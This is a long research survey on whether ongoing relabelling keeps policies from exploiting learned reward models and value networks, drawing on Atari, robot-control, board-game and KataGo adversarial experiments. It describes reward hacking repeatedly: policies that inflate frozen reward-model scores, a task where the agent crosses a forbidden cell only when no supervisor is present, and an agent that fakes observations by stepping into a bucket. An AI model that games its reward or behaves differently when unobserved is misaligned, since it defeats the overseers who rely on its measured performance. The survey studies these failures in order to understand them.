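Robotics researchers worked out the benefit of such labels before RLHF existed. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) studies programs that learn to act by copying an expert. A program trained only on situations the expert encountered can do badly after its first mistake, because it is then in a situation the expert never faced. If it errs with probability ε per step on the expert's path, it can make up to T²ε more mistakes than the expert over a task of T steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is up to 10 extra mistakes.

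Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), lets the program act, asks the expert what the program should have done in each situation it reached, adds the answers to the earlier data, and retrains. If the program errs with probability ε in the situations its own actions lead to, it makes at most uTε more mistakes than the expert, where u is the most mistakes that a single wrong action can add. With u = 1, this bound is 0.1 mistakes instead of 10. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u is about as large as T and the advantage disappears.

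DAgger guarantees that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the trained policies does nearly as well in the situations it encounters as the best single policy could do on all the collected data. The guarantee requires an expert who can choose an action in any situation and a "no-regret" learning method, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Such methods are known for convex losses, where every local minimum is a global one. Deep networks don't have convex losses, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover AlphaZero or RLHF.

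The experiments illustrate the theory. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a program trained only on a human expert's laps didn't improve when given more of them, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., the program trained on expert play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get free.

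DAgger corrects a policy directly. In RLHF the labels correct an evaluator, and a separate step optimizes the policy against it. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to this. Their program learns a model of how a helicopter moves and plans a policy that looks best according to the model. Where data is scarce, the model may underestimate the cost of a manoeuvre, and the planner then heads for exactly those manoeuvres. Leaving out errors of the planner itself, the extra cost compared with some good policy is at most

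- ½(c + c\*) H ε with a fixed dataset
- c\* H ε with repeated data collection

Here c is the largest coverage ratio of the learned policy and c\* is that of the good policy, both relative to the exploration data. ε is the model's average prediction error on its training data, and H is a scale factor that grows with the length of the task. If c is 500 and c\* is 2, the multiplier of Hε drops from 251 to 2. Ross and Bagnell also show that the fixed-data bound is tight, meaning that the loss is that large in some problems.

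Repeated collection removes c because half of each new batch comes from running the current policy. The other half comes from exploration, such as an expert's flights, and c\* depends on how well this half covers good behaviour. Labelling a policy's own behaviour can't reveal a good option that the policy never tries. In the helicopter simulator, an earlier algorithm that used expert flights only in the first round improved at first, then levelled off. The version that drew half of every batch from exploration learned to hover with all three kinds of exploration data tested, while training on fixed data succeeded with only one. Despite the guarantee, the method can still produce a poor policy if no model in the chosen class fits the combined data, but developers would see that as a high training error.

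Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, prove related results for RLHF itself, with the usual KL penalty in the objective. They assume that a true reward between 0 and 1 exists, that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to that reward, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. Because of these features, a label on one response can help estimate the rewards of others. Under these assumptions, repeated labelling with deliberate exploration has finite-sample guarantees.

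Learning from a fixed dataset does too, if the algorithm is pessimistic and lowers its reward estimates where the data is thin. Pessimism counters overrating without new labels, because the policy has no reason to choose responses that the evaluator marks down as unfamiliar. But it also marks down unfamiliar responses that are good. Song and colleagues add that the strongest pessimistic method they know of is too hard to compute for language models.

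Xiong and colleagues measure the KL penalty from the original model in every round of iterated RLHF. Some related methods measure it from the previous round's policy, which Xiong and colleagues point out resembles optimizing the reward with no penalty. Small steps in each round can then take the policy any distance from the original model, so it may keep moving away from the data its reward model was trained on.

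### Retraining can settle in a poor place

Repeated retraining might never converge, or it might converge to a bad model. *Performative Prediction* (2020) analyzes both possibilities. It studies predictions that change the data they are later tested on, as a reward model's scores do by changing what the policy writes. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data that results from its use returns the same model. Repeated retraining converges quickly to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data doesn't change too much when the model does. If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge.

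Retraining can move a reward model away from a stable point if labellers react too strongly to changes in the policy. Suppose the reward model gives a bonus for long answers. A bigger bonus makes the policy pad its answers more, and labellers who read the padded answers then support a smaller bonus. If the next bonus equals 2.2 minus 1.2 times the current bonus, a bonus of 1 stays at 1. But a bonus that starts at 1.10 goes to 0.88, then 1.14, then 0.83, and moves further from 1 every round.

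Keeping old data can fix this. If the reward model in the example trains equally on the last two rounds, the bonus settles at 1. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that using data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems. Another option, described in the survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), is to penalize large jumps between retrainings.

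Retraining can converge to a stable model that is far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. They develop methods that minimize a model's loss on the data it gives rise to, instead of just looking for a stable point. For a policy's evaluator, even minimizing that loss may not be enough. Suppose that opening A is worth 0.1 and the value network rates it correctly, while opening B is worth 0.5 but is rated −0.2. A policy that always picks the higher rating plays A forever. Its games confirm the rating of A but provide no data on B. The prediction error on those games is already at its minimum of zero, yet the policy does 0.4 worse than it could.

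Only exploration can correct self-play's low estimate of opening B, as with any other position it underrates. A language model also explores, by sampling at random, but it won't find a response that it has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing.

### Whether new labels are right on average

All these guarantees rely on new labels that are correct, at least on average. The labels come from the simulated helicopter's movement in Ross and Bagnell's work, and from the rules of the game in chess. A single game result is a noisy and slightly outdated label, but the policy cannot make a loss count as a win.

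The theorems rely on human labels reflecting the true reward, which is partly true by definition. Song and colleagues define the true reward as the one implicit in people's choices, and Xiong and colleagues assume that their labels come from it. This standard therefore measures only how well a policy does according to the labellers. DAgger has the same limitation because it measures the learner against the expert, so the learner inherits the expert's flaws.

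There may be no single reward behind the choices. If one labeller ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Song and colleagues say their assumptions exclude it.

Random mistakes by labellers are a smaller problem than shared ones, because collecting more labels averages out only the random ones. If labellers all overrate flattery by half a point, a thousand more labels will make the average rating more precise but still half a point too high. Human judges do make some systematic errors of this kind, and training a policy for their approval rewards behaviour that exploits those errors.

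In the best-of-1,000 example, the evaluator's error had a variance of 1, which reduced the true quality of the chosen response from 3.24, the value a perfect evaluator would achieve, to 2.29. If half of this variance came from too little data and half from a bias shared by all the judges, unlimited relabelling would remove only the first half. The true quality of the chosen response would rise to 2.65, recovering a little over a third of the loss. Its average score would be 3.97, which is 1.32 too high, but judges checking it would also give it 3.97 on average because they share the bias.

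## Experiments that freeze a learned reward or its data in games and control tasks

The cleanest way to test the usual explanation would be to stop correcting the evaluator partway through a single training run, change nothing else, and see whether the policy starts to exploit it. Atari games and simulated robots suit this test because they have a true score. Researchers can hide that score from the policy, train the policy on a learned reward model, and use the hidden score as the gold score. They can also have a program label the clips by which earned more points, so labellers' mistakes can't cause a failure. Several teams have run experiments close to this one, though most also changed something else.

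### Collecting all the labels at the start

Christiano and colleagues normally spread their labels over the whole of training. On Atari, 500 comparisons came from an untrained policy that moved at random, and about 5,000 more came from the policy as it improved. In one variation they collected all the labels at the beginning. A program still produced roughly the same number of labels from the true score, so the main change was which behaviour the labels covered.

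The team plotted the scores as learning curves without giving numbers, and called this variation's performance poor. They explained that a policy reaches new situations as it learns, and a reward model fitted to early clips captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. With labels collected throughout training, policies did about as well in Pong as those trained on the true score.

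A point won in Pong is worth +1 and a point lost is worth −1. A player who moves at random loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few won ones. If the reward model has learned only the penalty, an endless rally and a 21–0 win both total 0, the highest total available, so training doesn't push the policy to win points. The reward model's error in this case is that it misses a reward, rather than that it overrates something.

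This is a harsher form of freezing than in chatbot training, because Christiano and colleagues' early clips came from a policy that couldn't yet play, whereas chatbot developers collect labels on answers from a model that already writes fluently.

### Training a new policy on a finished reward model

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues froze reward models that had already guided successful runs. They first trained policies on nine Atari games for 50 million steps each. Every policy began by imitating an expert's recorded games and then learned from a reward model. In the fullest version, the reward model received 500 labels before this second stage and 6,300 during it. Each label was a comparison of two clips, each 25 steps or about 1.7 seconds long. The 6,800 labels therefore covered at most 340,000 steps, less than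 1% of the policy's experience.

The policy trained for 100,000 steps against a fixed reward model, then the reward model trained on all the labels collected so far. This cycle repeated 500 times. The published schedule works out to about 50 new comparisons per cycle at the start and about 5 by the end.

For the frozen test, the team took the reward model from the best run, stopped updating it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though the original had spent its early training on a half-finished reward model. In these three games, the score from the reward model rose during training while the game score collapsed.

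Live training had worked reasonably well in the same games. With some automatically labelled demonstrations added, average scores were about 35,000 in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye. The Private Eye score was higher than the 42,500 that the same algorithm reached when trained on the true score.

Two things probably made these reward models easier to exploit. Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye give points rarely, so most pairs of clips tie and their labels carry little information. The reward models were also less accurate over short stretches of play than over long ones, and Ibarz and colleagues say that a policy can exploit slightly mistimed rewards. For example, if a reward model gives credit just before the player picks up a treasure, a policy could repeatedly approach the treasure and back away.

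Ibarz and colleagues argue that live training closes such loopholes because labels start to cover an exploit once it takes up much of the policy's play. Even a few labels can be enough. If an exploit makes up a tenth of the play, a random pair of clips includes it 19% of the time, so five comparisons per cycle will include it about once on average.

Exploitation still began in some live runs, where the game score dropped as the reward model's score rose, especially when the labels were noisy. The game score later recovered, and the team found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. These recoveries may be better evidence for correction than the frozen test, because each happened within a single run, with the same policy throughout.

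The frozen test stops the labels and starts a new policy at the same time. The new policy may reach situations that the original never visited, where the reward model has no labels. Stopping the labels halfway through a run and continuing with the same policy would remove this confound, as would training a second new policy on the finished reward model while labels keep coming in. Ibarz and colleagues report neither experiment.

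### Protecting one policy without fixing the reward model

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied in more detail what happens to new policies trained on a frozen reward model. Their main task was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward. The reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons, collected in 50 rounds as the original policy trained. The team varied how long the policy trained between rounds, from about 20,000 to about 160,000 steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. They trained ten reward models per setting, froze each one, and trained five new policies on it, which gave 50 new policies per setting.

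More training between rounds improved the original policy and made the new policies worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the labelled clips explain this. With long gaps between rounds, the original policy soon ran well, so nearly all the clips showed good running, whereas with short gaps the clips ranged from bad to good running. A reward model trained mostly on good running may learn to distinguish fast running from faster running but give poor guidance to a new policy that can't yet run.

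A reward model that is updated during training can train its own policy well and still be unreliable. It only needs to score accurately what the policy currently does and might try next, and its scores for regions the policy has never visited go uncorrected. The policy's weights also retain what it learned from earlier versions of the reward model, even if training on the latest version could no longer teach the same behavior.

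Suppose a reward model contains 20 loopholes, and each training run finds 5 at random. Live labels close the 5 that the original policy finds, leaving 15 open. A new policy also finds 5. On average, 3.75 of those are still open, and the chance that all 5 are closed is 1 in 15,504. Real runs probably overlap much more, because similar policies tend to find similar loopholes, but the original policy's success is still weak evidence of how many remain. Training an opponent against a frozen Go program tests a value network in a similar way.

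The pattern did not appear in a small grid world with 100 cells, where longer training between rounds didn't noticeably hurt new policies. McKinney and colleagues think the original policy there either found the best behaviour or failed to explore at all, which left little room for a gradual decline. They also caution that HalfCheetah has a very simple true reward, and that the failures in Atari may have a different cause.

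In a larger grid world, they tested whether averaging several reward models helps. The grid had two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the policy earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original policy rarely entered the outer room, so few labels covered it, and single reward models sometimes scored places there too high. Some new policies trained on a single reward model did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When trained on the average of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original.

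Averaging works because the five networks make different mistakes where they have few labels. If their errors were independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.45, and the most overrated cell would stand out less. Averaging made almost no difference to the original policy, so an experiment that measured only that policy would not have shown the improvement.

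### When freezing does no harm

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, report a test in which freezing often helped. They planted false rewards in seven tasks, four in grid worlds and three with simulated robots. For example, one robot arm was meant to reach a target but could also earn a bonus of 50 by holding its tip in a small region for 15 steps. The true score excluded this bonus. Policies trained on the observed reward, which included the false rewards, learned to collect them.

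In the "Freeze RM" baseline, Opryshko and colleagues fitted a reward model to data that contained none of the false rewards. For the robots, this data came from random movement, which almost never triggers a false reward. They then froze the model and trained the policy on it. In five of the seven tasks, with ten runs per task, this policy matched one trained on the true score. They explain that they had to freeze the reward model because one that kept training would have learned to predict the false rewards.

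The other two tasks show the limits of freezing. In Absent Supervisor, the shortest path to the goal crosses a forbidden cell, and the policy is penalized for taking it only if a supervisor is present. The reward model was trained on a version in which the supervisor was always present. When the supervisor was then absent half the time, the policy's true score fell sharply, and nine of the ten runs ended below the worst run trained on the true score. The observed reward also stayed low, so the policy hadn't successfully exploited the planted flaw. The reward model apparently gave wrong scores in situations it wasn't trained on.

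In Tomato Watering, a policy can step into a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. Freezing the reward model doesn't help much, because its only input is the altered observation. The observed reward rose far above what the policy could earn by actually watering tomatoes, and the true score fell.

Freezing could fail in a single run even where it worked on average. One of the ten policies for Ant, a four-legged robot, exploited errors in the frozen reward model. Its predicted return rose far above any possible true return while its true performance collapsed. The average hardly changed because the other nine runs didn't fail this way.

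Frozen reward models gave opposite results on HalfCheetah in this experiment and in McKinney and colleagues' work. The data may explain some of the difference. Opryshko and colleagues fitted their reward model to numerical rewards from random movement, so its data covered the clumsy behaviour that a policy starts with. McKinney and colleagues' worst reward models had learned from comparisons between clips of good running. A frozen reward model can be good enough if its errors are in states the policy does not visit, but it is hard to predict before training which states the policy will visit.

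Opryshko and colleagues' own method keeps updating the reward model but screens the experience it learns from. When an observed reward differs from the predicted one, the method trains two copies of the policy, one with the new experience and one without. It discards the experience if the current evaluator gives the first copy a lower score. The method performed about as well as training on the true score in all seven tasks, although in Tomato Watering it needed a world model whose predictions the bucket couldn't distort. It also needs initial data free of false rewards. In the grid world where the team varied the amount of this data, the method did no better than ordinary training when it had none.

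### True rewards from another policy's play

In the experiments with frozen reward models, the reward model gets no new labels while the policy trains. The converse experiment keeps the true rewards but trains the policy on a fixed set of recorded play instead of its own experience, as is usual in offline reinforcement learning.

Most of this work uses Q-learning, in which a network learns the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. After an action earns reward r and leads to situation s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards

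r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available next. The reward r is true, but the second term comes from the network's own estimates, as in MuZero's bootstrapped targets.

Suppose that in s′, action A is worth 1 and action B is worth 0. The recorded player always chose A, so the records never show B, and the network happens to rate B at 1.5. The maximum picks B, so with γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward, the target for the previous action is 1.485 when it should be 0.99. A policy that could act would correct this error by trying B and earning nothing, which would lower B's rating, but the error persists when the policy learns only from the records.

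Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error. They trained two policies at the same time to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Both learned from the same recorded experience with the same algorithm, but only one controlled the robot while the data was being collected. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the acting policy stayed stable. In another test, a policy learned from an expert's recordings. It soon chose actions the expert never took, because it overrated them, and failed to learn the task.

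Fujimoto and colleagues restrict the policy to actions similar to those in the data, so it avoids actions whose ratings are untested. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same weakness on Atari with data from a single policy. Existing algorithms scored below both the policy that produced the data and a standard Q-learning program that collected its own data. A version of the restricted method outperformed the other algorithms trained on the fixed data.

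Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expanded the shared-data test into a larger set of experiments called tandem learning. An active network plays an Atari game, and a passive network with different starting weights trains on the same batches of data in the same order. Across 57 games, the passive network generally failed to learn well from data that was good enough for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two networks rated different actions highest in more than 75% of situations on average.

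The team then changed the passive network's training in several ways:

| Change to the passive network's training | Effect |
|---|---|
| Targets computed by the active network | Gap narrows only a little |
| More updates on the same data | Performance gets worse |
| A larger store of past play | Decline slows, but a large gap remains |
| 10–20% of the data from its own play | Gap shrinks substantially |
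| 50% of the data from its own play | Gap disappears |

Training the passive network on the active network's targets removed its extra overestimation, but it still played badly in all but the easiest games. So self-reinforcing overestimation makes the problem worse but is not its main cause. The network's ratings of actions that rarely appeared in the data mattered more.

The results for self-generated data fit coverage theory, since the policy's coverage ratio is at most about 2 when 50% of the data comes from its own play, and at most about 10 when 10% does.

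Ostrovski and colleagues also ran a "forked" version, which comes closest to the clean test. They stopped a run and copied the network. The original kept playing without learning, while the copy kept learning from the original's play. The copy therefore started as a good player, with data from the same policy it started with. Its performance still collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games. As soon as its weights changed, it began to favor actions that the original rarely took, so it received little data about them.

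The same thing happened even when the copy trained on the actual returns from the original's games, with no estimates in the targets. This is close to how AlphaZero's value network learns from finished games, except that the games came from a policy that no longer changed. The copy predicted the returns of typical play accurately, but it misjudged unusual actions and sometimes overrated them, so it played badly when it acted on its own ratings.

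The team conjecture that deep reinforcement learning for control is "unstable on (almost) any fixed data distribution", which may be too strong. They suspect that another group got much better results with fixed Atari data because it used all 200 million steps of a training run, whereas their own passive network used only the latest million. The original AlphaGo also played well with a value network trained on a fixed set of games, but it didn't rely on that network alone, while the networks in the tandem experiments just took the action they rated highest. We can't infer from these experiments how fast AlphaZero would decline if its supply of new games stopped.

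### On-policy labels that reward the wrong thing

The tandem experiments suggest that a policy can fail even with true rewards if it doesn't learn from data from its own play. Ibarz and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which human labellers kept labelling new clips of the policy's play but didn't always agree with the true score. The labellers were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. They labelled new clips about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps, and the team trained one policy per game for each of two label budgets.

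In most games human labels worked about as well as labels from the true score, and in Beamrider they worked better. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout and Pong, the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the policy could gain reward by letting the ball drop, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labellers marked the policy down for dying, which the game does not punish, and the policy became passive.

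Random mistakes did less damage. The labellers made errors in 5% to 10% of comparisons, and when the team added errors at that rate to program-generated labels, most games were little affected. Montezuma's Revenge was an exception, so its poor result probably reflects both mistakes and the labellers' different idea of good play. In Pong, the policy improved significantly when the label budget doubled from 3,400 to 6,800, so some of the shortfall there may have come from having too few labels.

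Whether these policies exploited their reward models depends on which measure is used as the gold score. A policy that drops the ball to get an easy hit is playing badly by the game's score, but it may be doing what the labellers asked for, and the same people could reward it again in another round of labelling. The difference is visible in Atari because the games have a built-in score that can be compared with the labellers' judgments.

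## Errors that remain in trained game evaluators

The usual explanation for AlphaZero's clean record assumes that game results make its value network accurate. Researchers can check this directly in small games, where a computer can work out the result of any position under perfect play. In full-size Go, they have to train an opponent to find the errors.

### Wrong values behind perfect play

In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on 500,000 games of tic-tac-toe. It soon played perfectly against an opponent that never made a mistake. They then compared the value network's estimate for every legal position with the true result.

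About 4% of the estimates had a squared error above 3, out of a possible 4. In these cases, the network rated a certain win below −0.73 or a certain loss above +0.73.

The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never reached. As a control, the team started training games from random legal positions, so the network trained on many results from each one, and the large errors almost disappeared. The rules determined the results in both versions, so the labels were equally correct, but the games covered different positions.

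Exploratory moves in the training games can't explain the large errors, because the control network also learned from games with exploratory moves and made almost no such errors.

In some positions the policy favoured a winning move while the value network predicted a loss. Search hid such errors during play because tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine moves, so the program's 25 simulations per move often reached finished positions. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), which covers the same experiments, reports that the program played considerably worse when it chose moves from its policy network alone.

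Grupen and colleagues also looked for errors in Connect Four and in tic-tac-toe on a 4×4 board. They had a trained AlphaZero play itself, always choosing the move its search ranked lowest, which led to neglected positions. After 100,000 games, they had found 52,768 Connect Four endgame positions and 10,241 from 4×4 tic-tac-toe with a squared error above 1. Because the procedure was designed to find errors, these counts show that errors are easy to find but not how common they are among all positions, of which Connect Four has over 4 trillion.

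### Learning values one move at a time

AlphaZero labels every position in a game with the final result, but there are other ways to use the rules. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, compared it with approximate value iteration (AVI), which looks only one move ahead. AVI trains the value network V towards

y(s) = max [ R(s, a) − γ V(s′) ]

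where the maximum runs over all legal moves a, and s′ is the position after the move. R(s, a) is the result if the move ends the game and zero otherwise. The minus sign is there because V(s′) is the value for the opponent, who moves next. If some move wins at once, the rules supply the label directly. Further from the end, AVI bootstraps, as MuZero does in Atari games, and true results spread backwards one move at a time. AVI uses no tree search in training. It plays the move with the highest rating, except that it plays a random one 30% of the time.

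In Connect Four and in Hex on a 7×7 board, AVI's values were closer to the exact solutions than AlphaZero's, and the gap grew during training. AVI was more accurate even though AlphaZero learns from full game results and most of AVI's labels come from the network it is training. More search improved AlphaZero's values, but even with 512 simulations per move they were less accurate than AVI's. All 20 AVI runs in each game were stable. Boige and colleagues hypothesize that taking turns may help, because an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the opponent one move earlier, so errors may partly cancel.

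The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because the two methods also explore differently. AVI plays many random moves, and the main test positions came from random play, so AVI's training may have covered those positions better.

Measuring error against exact solutions also gives AVI an advantage, because its labels are meant to approximate the value under perfect play, while AlphaZero's labels are the results of its own training games. Suppose a player has one winning move, and the program finds it in 80% of its training games and loses the rest. AlphaZero's average label is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while AVI's label is 1 once it has learned the winning move's value. Compared with the exact solution, even a perfectly trained AlphaZero network would be 0.4 too low.

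AVI's values were also more useful in play. When the team kept AlphaZero's policy and search but replaced its value network with AVI's, the program made fewer errors against a perfect opponent at every search budget they tried. The same swap strengthened MiniZero, an independently trained AlphaZero program, in Othello and 9×9 Go. Accurate values therefore don't seem to require full game results, at least in games of this size, as long as the rules score the final positions.

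### An opponent trained against a frozen KataGo

Nobody can solve full-size Go, but a trained opponent can reveal some of an evaluator's errors. KataGo, which learned by AlphaZero-style self-play, was the strongest open-source Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) wrote *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They froze its network and used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it.

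The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights. When its search came to KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's policy network to predict the reply. It first trained against an early version of KataGo without search. Whenever it was winning often enough, training moved on to later versions and then to more search.

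The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. The team then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured it.

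Training the second adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is one simulation of the search. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. The adversary loses to amateurs.

KataGo's value network usually put KataGo's chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Wang and colleagues also cite Timbers and colleagues, who attacked a replica of AlphaZero and won 90% of games when it played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

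### How this differs from exploiting a reward model

The attack resembles RLHF with a frozen reward model, because both train a policy against a network that can't learn from what the policy does. It is even more similar to the Atari and HalfCheetah experiments that trained new policies on finished reward models.

But the adversary is rewarded for winning under the real rules, so its proxy and gold scores are the same and it isn't overoptimizing. The gap between proxy and gold is on KataGo's side. KataGo picks moves that its search rates highly, and its estimated chance of winning rises above 99% before it loses. KataGo loses because of its own evaluation errors, whereas a policy in RLHF is rewarded for the evaluator's errors.

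The attack also needs an opponent that steers the game towards the mistake, and self-play doesn't normally supply one. In a two-player game, a position that the network overrates for Black is equally underrated for White. Suppose the network gives Black +0.98 in a position where White could capture a ring. Black would aim for that position, but the same network gives White −0.98, so White would choose a different line much earlier if it could. Games reach the position only if White makes several moves in a row that the network judges to be mistakes.

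Even then, White has to see the capture. If White shares Black's misjudgement and plays elsewhere, Black wins and the result confirms the rating of +0.98. The rating is correct in the sense that Black does win under the program's current play, and it becomes wrong only when someone else takes over White. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) similarly suspect, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, that playing only against an identical opponent discourages exploration and leaves the program with a way of judging groups that fails on rings.

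### Retraining against each new attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. This worked against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against a KataGo network using just 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

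The developers added more positions, including some that online players had found, until the share reached a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues then attacked the December 2023 network with two adversaries. A retrained ring adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The other adversary won 91% at 512 visits without using rings. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, where the rule against repeating a position then stopped KataGo from recapturing. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks, but another ring adversary beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

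Tseng and colleagues also ran their own defence, the closest anyone has come to iterated RLHF in a board game. In each of nine rounds, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped rising. The adversary then trained against the new defender.

Within each round, the retrained defender soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training on, using 256 visits. The final defender also beat all the earlier adversaries. Coverage theory would predict this, because when 18% of games are against one adversary, the coverage ratio for that adversary's play is at most about 5.6, but the theory gives no guarantee for the next adversary.

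The ninth adversary, trained with about a quarter as much compute as the final defender, won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The team also trained a separate adversary, starting from an early version of Wang and colleagues' adversary and never playing it against the intermediate defenders. It won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the defender's compute. Both adversaries still captured rings, although the rings and the stones inside them looked different. A human player would find all the variants about equally easy to stop.

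The defence had a price in ordinary strength too. With 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo won 66% of games against the final defender.

These experiments matter for RLHF because the labels were better than any human labeller could provide. Each new batch contained true results from games against the latest exploit, yet a new optimizer still found another exploit of the same kind. But the test was also harsher than RLHF usually is. An adversary can play arbitrarily strange moves, while a KL penalty keeps a language model fairly close to its starting point. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think that a defender might become fully robust if trained on a large enough collection of attacks, so finding attacks with less compute could help.

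### Would enough search remove the errors?

It can be argued that the value network's errors should not matter in the long run, because a search that runs long enough reaches the end of every line of play, where the rules determine the score. The program then plays for the true result without relying on the network's estimates. On this view, the network only saves time by storing the results of earlier searches, and more search will correct any that are wrong.

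This claim is correct for unlimited search, but it depends on the rules of the game determining the result of each finished position. If a reward model scored those positions instead, unlimited search would reliably find whichever ones the model scored highest, including those it overrated most.

The question for Go is how quickly the errors fade with the amount of search a program can afford. In the results of Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues, that depends heavily on the attack:

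| Program under attack | Adversary | Adversary's wins with less search | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Later ring attack | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| Defender after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
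| Defender after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |

More search helped every time. It was almost a complete defence against the separately trained adversary, but it helped very slowly against the original attack. Raising the search from 4,096 to 10 million visits, about 11 doublings, lowered the original adversary's win rate by only about two points per doubling, to 72%. If that continued, KataGo would need roughly 900 times more search to win half its games. Ten million visits already take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so each move would take over a month. This extrapolation is crude because the 72% comes from only 50 games, but search at any practical scale clearly didn't stop the original attack.

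Part of the reason is that the search spends most of its visits on moves that the policy and value networks favour, so an error in the networks can also keep the search away from the line that would expose it. Averaging over many positions probably doesn't help much either, because the ring is on the board in all of them.

Search can correct a chess program's initial choice of move, but it can also fail to do so. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. *Impartial Games* (2022) gives a position with a forced mate in two moves where Leela's policy network first favoured a different move, but its search found the mate in less than a millisecond. In a harder puzzle from *Chess AI* (2021), Leela failed to find a forced mate after searching 60 million positions. It had devoted 92.5% of the search to a single first move, partly because its policy network gave that move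 a higher probability.

### Changing the network or the starting positions

KataGo and most similar programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer suggested that this might be why they misjudge large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program learned only from self-play and reached roughly the level of top human players. A retrained adversary still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

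A mixture of convolutional and transformer designs may do better. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated the two kinds of block and tested the network on 24 games from Wang and colleagues' attack. The chance that the attack would work fell from 70% with a purely convolutional network to 24% with the mixed one, and the mean squared error on ring positions fell from 2.58 to 1.07. That error is still slightly worse than rating every position at 0, which would give an error of 1 because results are scored as +1 or −1. The researchers also didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, and new adversaries broke the earlier defences.

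Ju and colleagues trained these networks on a million games between strong human players. The convolutional network still misjudged rings, so this weakness can arise without self-play. Human games presumably contain few large rings too.

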